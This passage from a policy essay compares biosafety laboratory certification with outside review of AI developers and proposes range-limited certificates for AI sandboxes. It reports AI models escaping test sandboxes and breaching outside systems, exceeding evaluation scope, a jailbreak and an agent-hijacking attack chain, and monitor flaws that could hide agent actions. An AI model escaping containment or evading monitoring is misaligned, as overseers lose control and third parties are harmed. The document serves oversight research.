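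White House staff offered no comments on the draft report, and when they responded in 2012, they disagreed with the recommendation, which GAO lists as closed and not implemented. Also in 2012, Memarzadeh and DiBerardinis wrote that no federal agency provided consistent oversight of these laboratories and that no standard applied to all of them. In July 2014, after safety lapses at CDC's own laboratories, GAO again found that oversight was fragmented and left laboratories to police themselves, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

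The federal government has since changed how it supervises research more than how it supervises laboratory facilities. A policy it released in 2026 requires researchers, their institutions and federal agencies to identify and manage the highest-risk biological research before any public money is awarded, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*. NIH's draft replacement for its guidelines does cover facilities, but it leaves each institution's own committee to assess them.

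### Certifying the room and licensing the work

Other countries give a central body more control over new laboratories. The Scientist, reporting on GAO's findings, contrasted the United States with the United Kingdom, where a central body must approve or license new high-containment laboratories.

In Australia, under the Gene Technology Act 2000, an organisation can apply to the Gene Technology Regulator, an independent government official, to certify a facility for work with genetically modified organisms at a particular level of physical containment. The Regulator may grant the certificate only if the facility meets the requirements in the Regulator's guidelines, and can suspend or cancel it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the holder has broken one of the certificate's conditions.

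A certificate for a room does not authorise any particular experiment in it, so the work needs separate authorisation. For riskier experiments, the organisation must obtain a licence from the Regulator, which considers what the modified organism could do to people and the environment. The licence may specify the type of certified facility where the work must take place. Refusing a licence because the organism is too dangerous does not affect the room's certificate, and nobody has to reassess the organism if the certificate lapses because the room has deteriorated.

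In Singapore, government-approved private certifiers inspect BSL-3 facilities each year, while the government decides who may possess the listed organisms. In China, the State Council's 2004 regulations on laboratory biosafety require BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories to obtain national accreditation. Accredited laboratories then need separate approval from the health or agricultural authorities for experiments with highly pathogenic organisms.

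A regulator that certifies rooms has a list of them, which would solve the problem of the unregistered American laboratories. Under the Australian scheme, however, a laboratory that works only with unmodified organisms does not need this certificate, although other Australian rules may apply. Certifying the building would not have prevented the infection at Texas A&M, because the failures GAO found there were in training and reporting.

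### Internal review at AI companies

At an AI company, the same organisation usually fills every role in the first instance.

| Role | US laboratory with select agents | Other US BSL-3 laboratory | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criterion | Federal programme | Owner, usually drawing on the federal manual | Developer |
| Runs the test | Laboratory, or a firm it hires | Laboratory, or a firm it hires | Developer, and outsiders it invites |
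| Judges the result | Laboratory first, then federal staff | Owner | Developer |
| Can stop the work | Laboratory or federal programme | Owner | Developer's leadership |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. In both companies, the people responsible for the safety decision work for a business that loses money when a release is late.

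OpenAI's nonprofit adds another layer of oversight. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards the company's restructuring as a major loss for the public, but writes that the nonprofit kept a critical safety responsibility. The group calls the Hugging Face attack the most significant test of that arrangement so far. The nonprofit is a more independent judge than a panel of executives, though it is still part of the same organisation.

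The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes internal review as the norm. Under the developers' frameworks, internal teams assess what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, and outside assessors can "complement and support" them. For example, outside assessors can examine how the developer carried out its assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. OpenAI reasonably argues that outside assessors add protection against "self-confirmation".

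A developer that sets its own criteria can also change them. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the "warning sign evaluations" it had originally promised. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website, but its main list of revisions did not explicitly mention it.

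There may have been good reasons to revise a plan from 2023, when nobody had yet built safeguards of this kind. The biosafety manual has also been revised, over six editions, but a laboratory can't replace an edition it finds inconvenient with one of its own.

### Government testers

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made the first formal agreements for government testing in the United States. They agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute both work with the companies under voluntary agreements.

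These testers have found flaws that the companies missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and would have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. Testers with only conventional security expertise might have dismissed the two flaws, so the team's knowledge of AI agents helped.

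The release of GPT-5.5 showed the limits of a voluntary arrangement. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

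That is a little strong, given that OpenAI cited outside red-teamers too. But OpenAI ran that campaign, and the institute had just shown that it could find something serious in less than a day's work. The institute ran a test, but OpenAI judged the repair and decided to go ahead. The laboratory equivalent would be an inspector seeing air leave the room, the owner reporting that the fan was fixed, and the laboratory opening before the inspector could properly repeat the test.

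### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. He promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

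Outsiders had done shorter checks of this kind before. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has reviewed parts of several of Anthropic's risk reports. It published a review of the February 2026 report and then an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes the update anticipated (METR, 2026). In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models for misaligned behaviour. According to METR, they found new vulnerabilities.

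Anthropic's arrangement came first. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to those publicly without revealing the redacted content. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports these details, along with Reuters' earlier finding that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open as they went on.

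Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. The third tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access.

OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November and cover four organisations with different tasks. The blogger thezvi describes these tasks largely in the parties' own words.

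| Assessor | Task | Time | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated in the terms quoted | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
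| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models that are only for internal use |
| Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models during training | Not stated in the terms quoted | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings to be public |

Under Apollo's conditions, its staff cannot publish something they learned from an OpenAI employee unless they can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protects readers, because they will know that something is missing. But OpenAI also chooses in advance which employees may talk to Apollo freely. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation.

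Assessors need to meet employees who have noticed problems that management would rather not discuss, but under this rule those employees must be willing to let OpenAI know about the meeting. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

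Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which could affect its conclusions, but the conditions it lists come from the announcements. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

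The three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them far more. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals involved inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell assessors.

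On these terms, OpenAI has not delivered employee-like access. The agreements are still worth having, since no law forced the company to sign them and the assessors are credible. Their larger limitation is that they don't cover whether safeguards meet a declared level. OpenAI says the first assessments concern alignment and the safeguards for models during training and internal use. None of the four assessors is assigned to decide whether a released model's protections against biological misuse "sufficiently minimize" the risk. thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments either, which is the basic job of a laboratory inspector.

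Anthropic has arranged something closer to that kind of review, but on weaker terms. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 Risk Report and has already published a pilot review of the February version. For the pilot, it read the unredacted text, which partly fills the gap that redactions left in the 2025 safeguards report. However, SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, so it needs approval to publish. It also helped Anthropic develop the 2025 threat model, so it may be reviewing some of its own advice if the current report uses similar assumptions. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

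### The White House accord and the law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that appointed a weak auditor, or gave a good one too little access, would face criticism but no legal penalty under the accord.

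Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of AI auditors. An audit requirement guarantees an outside review, but the review's value depends on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the company's own framework, the auditor can establish whether staff followed it without judging whether it was strict enough. A registry makes it easier to find auditors and trace bad ones, but it does not by itself increase the number of people who know how to test a classifier.

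The European Union has taken the most direct approach. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this when the developer's information isn't enough to establish compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU market. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. It can also ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can therefore test a model, judge it and stop its use from outside the company, much as the select agent programme can with the work of a registered laboratory. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to test each model before release, so its effect depends on how often officials use these powers and whether they have enough staff.

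Courts provide another check, usually after incidents have happened. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that it would never have given to a voluntary assessor.

### Independence, secrecy and qualified people

Laboratories routinely pay the technicians who certify their safety cabinets. Few people worry about this, because an outside standard sets the limits and another technician could repeat the test the next day. A dishonest certifier would have to falsify a number. When a standard requires only that safeguards be "robust" or risks "sufficiently" small, an assessor who favors the company can reach the answer it wants without falsifying anything. For AI, independence therefore matters most in writing the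 criteria and judging the results. Under present agreements, outsiders mainly run tests, on questions the company has agreed to.

Financial ties to developers are one threat to evaluators' independence. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be competent and to have no shares in the developer or funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR also reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has little need for developers' fees. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, according to thezvi, who also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire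 for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

Even a well-funded nonprofit depends on the developer for access, which the developer can decline to renew. An assessor who expects to return next year therefore has some reason to word its findings gently. Fixed terms would help, as would requiring the developer to explain publicly why it ended an assessment. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Readers should then be able to see if access shrinks from one report to the next.

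Companies have real secrets to protect, but the information a developer considers crucial intellectual property can be the same information an assessor needs to judge the risk, which is why redactions cause so many disputes. Giving assessors access also creates hazards. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. Such tests sometimes run with lowered safeguards, so the tester needs good containment too. At METR, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It is reasonable for a developer to demand strong security from assessors before handing over an unreleased model, but harder to justify using security as a reason to choose which employees the assessors meet.

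The shortage of people may be the hardest constraint to remove. The Hugging Face inquiry had three outside researchers, who were given two days on site at first and eventually six. That is at most 18 person-days on site for an incident that involved about 1,200 agents. Mother Jones reports that the researchers acknowledged they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Apollo's assessment will have six people for four months, or roughly 24 person-months, which is far more time but for a much broader question.

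In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI laboratory. He compares them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and expects METR's staff to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. He works in an industry that sells security testing, but his arithmetic is hard to fault. METR's staff are also spread across both companies, so a blind spot in one small organisation's methods could affect the checks on two of the leading developers.

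Few people are qualified to do this work, so it matters which jobs they do first. The public would learn more about whether safeguards meet their declared level from two smaller jobs than from an open-ended search for misbehaviour, which can occupy any number of people. One is to read the full, unredacted argument for the safeguards and publish an opinion on it without needing the developer's approval. The other is to test the version the developer is about to release, after the last repair. The UK institute needed six hours to find its jailbreak in GPT-5.5, so a second attempt, on the final configuration, might have delayed the release by a few days.

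## Whether the check can be kept apart from the hazard

The experts who found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak had to know what a dangerous request about cyberattacks looks like. A technician who switches off a laboratory's exhaust fan needs no microbiology, because smoke at the door moves the same way whatever is in the freezers. This suggests a convenient division of labour, in which specialists argue about how dangerous an organism is while engineers get on with finding out whether the room works. The argument for it has three steps:

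1. People can state a tier as performance, such as "no air leaves the laboratory", without naming an agent.
2. They can test that performance with harmless stand-ins, such as smoke and oil mist.
3. They can therefore verify a facility without settling what anyone will use in it.

Determining how hazardous a pathogen or an AI model is can take a long time. SARS-CoV-2 kept its interim risk group for more than four years, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 without determining whether Claude Opus 4 needed it. Laboratories also have a more basic reason to keep the check apart from the hazard, since a failed test with live anthrax would release anthrax. The Federal Select Agent Program requires them to verify the air system before they open, when there is no pathogen in the room.

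### Air, filters and waste

The Federal Select Agent Program applies the same pass rule for fan and power failures whichever select agent a BSL-3 laboratory holds. Air from the laboratory must not get all the way outside the containment boundary. Smoke is a fair substitute for a microbe in this test because both drift with the air.

The substitute used to test filters is deliberately hard to catch. The 99.97 per cent figure conventionally refers to particles about 0.3 micrometres across, close to the size that filters catch least well. Larger particles run into the fibres, and much smaller ones jitter until they touch one. A filter that stops the test particles should therefore stop a bacterium at least as well, and the technician doesn't need to know which bacterium.

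A good stand-in has to be harmless and at least as hard to contain as the hazard it represents. Oil mist meets both requirements because a particle's size makes it hard to filter but is not what makes it infectious.

The check is harder to separate from the hazard in waste treatment. Laboratories test autoclaves with spores that are harder to kill than most disease-causing microbes. But prions, the misfolded proteins that cause Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, can survive a steam cycle that kills spores, so a laboratory that handles them needs a method shown to work on prions. The federal regulation requires a written procedure for "each validated method" of treating contaminated material, but doesn't specify which organism to validate it against. But for soft-walled enclosures called flexible film isolators, the Federal Select Agent Program asks in its training slides whether the decontamination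 methods are "appropriate for the given agents/activities", and nobody can answer that without knowing the agent.

### "Sufficient to contain"

Legal compliance also depends on the hazard. Under 42 CFR 73.12(b), reproduced in eCFR's *Biosafety*, a laboratory's biosafety and containment procedures "must be sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin". Its written plan must also be "commensurate with the risk" of the agent, "given its intended use". The Federal Select Agent Program's *Biosafety/Biocontainment Plan Guidance* adds that the plan should describe the hazards of each agent on the laboratory's registration, and recommends the agent summaries in the biosafety manual as a source. A laboratory with perfect test results therefore cannot show that it complies until someone states which agents or toxins it will hold.

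An invented example shows why the agent matters even when it isn't part of the test. Suppose two identical laboratories work with different organisms, and an accident in each sends a million infectious particles into the exhaust. Each filter stops exactly 99.97 per cent of them, so 300 particles escape from each building. That is 30 infectious doses if the first organism can infect a person with ten particles, but only 0.03 of a dose if the second needs 10,000. Both filters passed by the same margin, but the second laboratory's neighbours were much better protected.

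So engineers can measure a room's performance without knowing the agent, but they need to know the agent to decide whether that performance is enough. The argument for separation fails only if "verify" includes that decision. The Federal Select Agent Program separates the measurement from the decision in a single policy, which cites the sufficiency rule as its authority and then sets out an air test that applies to any agent. A room must pass the test for its containment to be sufficient, but the risk assessment has to determine what else the agent requires.

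The tier lets biologists and engineers work separately. Biologists decide that an organism needs BSL-3, and engineers test whether the room provides it. If the biologists later change their minds, as they did about SARS-CoV-2, the engineers' results are still valid.

### A sound building with a poor operation

A laboratory can be badly run even if its room is sealed tightly enough for its organism. The sufficiency rule covers this because its examples of containment include "operational and procedural safeguards" as well as the physical structure. The failures at Texas A&M were operational and procedural.

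This is a serious objection to treating a facility's test results as proof that the laboratory is safe. It is a weaker objection to separating the check from the hazard, because people can also rehearse procedures with stand-ins, such as by cleaning up a spill of dyed water. The regulation requires drills or exercises at least once a year, and the records must state how the drill tested the plan, what problems it exposed, what the laboratory did about them, and who took part (eCFR).

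Drills are weaker evidence than fan tests. Staff usually know that they are in a drill and may be more careful than they would be at the end of a long shift, whereas being observed doesn't change how a fan performs. The right response to an exposure also depends partly on the organism, since some exposures may need urgent treatment and others have no treatment. For Tier 1 agents, the most tightly controlled group, the regulation requires the laboratory to enrol staff in an occupational health programme. A drill with dyed water can show that people close the door and call the right number, but somebody who knows the organism has to write the medical instructions.

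### Safeguards against misuse

AI developers have more trouble defining a tier without reference to the hazard. Anthropic trained its ASL-3 classifiers to block "uses of concern" taken from its threat models. Someone had to decide which information was dangerous before anyone could build or test the classifiers. Without that decision, robustness would have no useful meaning, because a classifier that blocked every question would count as perfectly robust.

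A developer could still test a harmless topic, for example by training a classifier to block questions about cheese-making, paying people to extract recipes, and recording how many hours they needed. The testers would never see dangerous information, so the developer could recruit almost anyone. But the result might not carry over to weapons. Even Anthropic's chemical weapons questions are an uncertain guide to how the released system would handle an attacker's real questions, and questions about cheese-making would be less reliable.

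Stand-ins work better for checking that a safeguard is switched on. Antivirus engineers use the EICAR test file, a harmless string of text that scanners treat as a virus. An AI developer could choose a nonsense phrase that its classifiers must always block, and send it through every product and every partner's platform. If one platform returned an ordinary answer, the developer would know the classifiers weren't working there. Anthropic could use such results to fill the gap in its safeguards report on third-party platforms.

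But a system that catches the nonsense phrase every time may still miss a disguised question, and attackers keep finding new disguises. Any result for a misuse safeguard therefore depends on the subject of the questions and the techniques attackers knew at the time.

### Isolating an agent under test

A sandbox seems much more like a laboratory at first sight, because a barrier separates the AI agent inside from the internet outside. A developer can state the required performance, that nothing running inside may reach a system outside, without naming a model.

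Finding a harmless stand-in for an AI agent is much harder. Oil mist can be hard to contain without being dangerous. But an agent that is as hard to contain as a developer's strongest model has to be about as good at finding and exploiting weaknesses, and this skill is largely what makes the strongest model dangerous. A weaker model is safer to test with, but it may miss gaps that a stronger one would find.

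Persistence matters as well as skill. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company warns that models which keep working on a problem for a long time have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, it saw failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and it paused access. Suppose, for illustration, that a sandbox has a flaw which any single attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of finding. A model that gives up after five attempts would find it about 0.5 per cent of the time. For one that makes 2,000 attempts, the figure is:

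1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, or about 86 per cent

The sandbox and the skill behind each attempt are the same in both cases. A test with the first model would nearly always produce a pass, but that pass would be almost useless as evidence about the second.

### The failures of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the company's models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and compromised parts of its research infrastructure as well as systems at Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a highly capable research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a prototype that the company never intended to release.

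The models were running with reduced safeguards. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that OpenAI had expected them to stay in the sandbox. This is a little like letting staff work without safety cabinets because the room has passed its tests. The sandbox then had to contain, by itself, models that could look for its weaknesses.

The incident shows that isolation can fail against a capable model. It is weaker evidence that a stronger model can invalidate an earlier pass, since showing that would require a record of the same environment containing a weaker model in a comparable test. Human failures also contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their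 test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach. A better sandbox might have prevented the incident, but so might a rule to stop testing at any sign of escape, if people had followed it.

OpenAI also concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. If so, how secure a sandbox must be depends on a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. Two equally skilled models may need different sandboxes if only one of them tries to get around barriers.

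Other companies had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, writes that Anthropic and Meta both reported such incidents, all connected with tests run by the AI security firm Irregular.

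Testers can find some misconfigurations without the hazard present. If someone has left a supposedly closed environment connected to real networks, a simple script that tries to contact an outside address can reveal the mistake. The script is harmless, and the tester doesn't need to know which model will run there. Running it before each evaluation would take little effort, much like holding smoke at a laboratory door before the day's work. It would not find a weakness that only a skilled agent could exploit.

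On 3 August, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber evaluation run in controlled copies of real-world networks. The scope of a test is set partly by instructions, which a model may not follow even when every barrier holds, so testing only the barriers would not cover this problem.

### Testing containment with the strongest models

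OpenAI responded by tying its protections more closely to the hazard. In August, it made its new monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It required the strictest security for work with Astra or specialised cyber models. Naming models in these rules is like naming a biological agent in the definition of a biosafety tier.

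OpenAI also began testing containment with the AI models themselves. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the boundaries of its research environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it had fixed them, and it resumed training on 1 October.

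After the July incident, OpenAI had already removed many of the connections a model might use to reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. According to Business Standard, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave them limited access. This is better evidence than the July breach that the result depends on the tester, because OpenAI had kept these connections after a deliberate effort to reduce the risk. OpenAI then decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

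Removing a connection partly restores the separation between the check and the hazard. An inspector needs a very capable agent to judge whether a filtered connection is safe, but not to confirm that there is no connection. But the environment still contains shared equipment and software, and OpenAI's agents also found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

Another of OpenAI's measures makes the check depend less on the agent's ability. The company says it designed its network controls so that one compromised task or supporting service cannot, by itself, give a model unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. A tester can check this by taking control of one service, as if an agent had broken into it, and trying to reach anything beyond it. This closely resembles switching off a fan, since the tester can see what happens after a failure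 without first establishing how likely the failure is. The agent's skill still affects how well the remaining layers hold.

Monitoring is easier to test safely, because a recording of an incident can stand in for the agents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Agents in a recording can't react to being watched, and OpenAI already knew what this recording contained, so the result probably overstates how well the system works. A live incident in September is more persuasive evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitoring system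 flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

Testing with the strongest models has two drawbacks. The test brings the hazard into an environment that might not hold it, which laboratories avoid by testing with smoke. Under OpenAI's guidelines, using partly trained models to attack sandboxes should be "subject to a safety analysis", a condition quoted by The Indian Express. The result also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's strongest model in October may be an ordinary one by spring, and then the October result will show only that the environment could hold an ordinary model.

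Repairs also need testing. One of the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research reported in October could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

### Stating the range on the certificate

A laboratory or an AI developer can record the range of hazards for which a test result holds, much as a crane carries a plate that gives the heaviest load it can lift. The engineer who tested the crane didn't need to know whether it would lift pianos or bricks, but whoever uses it has to weigh the load. In the same way, the tester is responsible for the claim that the protection is good enough for any hazard within the recorded range, and the user has to show that the hazard falls within it.

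Safety cases already work this way. Under the UK institute's definition, which Anthropic adopted in an earlier piece on safety cases, the claim is that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Anthropic also gave a range of sorts in its ASL-3 safeguards report, where it named the threats its protection is weaker against.

For laboratories, the closest existing model is the certification record for a safety cabinet. Besides the test data and acceptance criteria, the Federal Select Agent Program expects the report to identify the cabinet by model, serial number and location, describe how it connects to the building's ducts, and give the date of the next test. A laboratory may certify a cabinet late if nobody has worked with select agents in it since the due date, and the cabinet should carry a sign forbidding such work in the meantime. The record lacks a description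 of the hazards for which a pass is enough.

### A laboratory certificate

If the invented university laboratory from earlier added that description, its certificate might read as follows (the details of the waste test are also invented).

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Facility | The main room and anteroom, with serial numbers for the fans and exhaust filter and the version of the control software |
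| Air | Testers staged a fan failure, a power failure and the return of power; no air left the containment boundary |
| Filter | Stopped 99.98 per cent of the test mist; the minimum is 99.97 |
| Waste | Steam at 121°C for 60 minutes killed the spores in the middle of bagged loads of up to 8 kilograms |
| Holds for | Bacteria and viruses that the biosafety committee has assigned to BSL-3 or below, that staff handle in a certified cabinet, and that this steam cycle is known to kill |
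| Does not cover | Prions, toxins, infected animals, or the training of staff |
| Ends | After one year for the yearly checks; immediately after a major change to the air system or a major problem with it |

The university built the laboratory for an airborne bacterium. Suppose a second team wants to study a virus there. The committee assigns the virus to BSL-3, and published data show that the steam cycle kills it. The virus falls within the stated range, so the university does not have to repeat any test of the room, though the team still needs its own procedures and training.

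A third team then asks to bring in prion samples. The air and filter results are still valid, but the certificate excludes prions because killing the spores used in the waste test is poor evidence that the same treatment would inactivate prions. The university has to validate another treatment before accepting the samples. If the certificate had said only "verified to BSL-3", somebody might have put the samples through the ordinary steam cycle and assumed that the waste was safe.

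### An AI certificate

Suppose a developer wants a certificate for the sandbox where it tests its models' hacking skills. Its strongest model at the time, Model A, solves 40 of 100 tasks in a fixed test of those skills.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Environment | Version 12 of the sandbox, with a list of every service connected to it |
| Criterion | Nothing running inside reaches any system that is not on the list |
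| Tested with | Model A, without its training to refuse harmful requests, under instructions to get out |
| Effort | 300 runs of 24 hours, with one agent in each |
| Result | No escapes; at 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is below about 1 per cent of runs |
| Holds for | Single agents in runs of up to 24 hours, using models that solve no more than 40 of the 100 tasks |
| Does not cover | Groups of agents, longer runs, models trained to be more persistent, or how staff respond to alarms |
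| Ends | After 60 days, or immediately if the environment changes |

The result is weaker than it looks, since an escape rate just below 1 per cent would still mean almost ten escapes, on average, in the next 1,000 runs. More runs without an escape would lower the upper limit on the rate, but would give little evidence about what a model other than Model A might try.

A model's score is also a less reliable measure than the weight of a crane's load. Loads of the same weight put about the same strain on the cable, but two models that each solve 40 tasks may have solved different ones, and one may be much better at the particular skill needed to escape. The developer should therefore treat a score within the range as permission to start carefully, with monitoring on, and should repeat the 300 attempts with any model that it trained in a substantially different way.

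A few months later the developer trains Model B, which solves 55 tasks. Model B is outside the range, so the certificate doesn't apply to it, even though the sandbox hasn't changed. To extend the range, the developer has to test the sandbox with Model B, which means running the model in an environment that hasn't been shown to contain it.

The developer can make that test less dangerous, though not harmless. It could begin with an early version of Model B on separate machines with no outside connection and nothing valuable nearby, in one-hour runs with staff watching and able to cut the power. If that version stays contained, the developer can allow longer runs and then test later versions. Each successful test would extend the certificate a little. The developer would have to finish this work before using the sandbox for Model B's ordinary evaluations.
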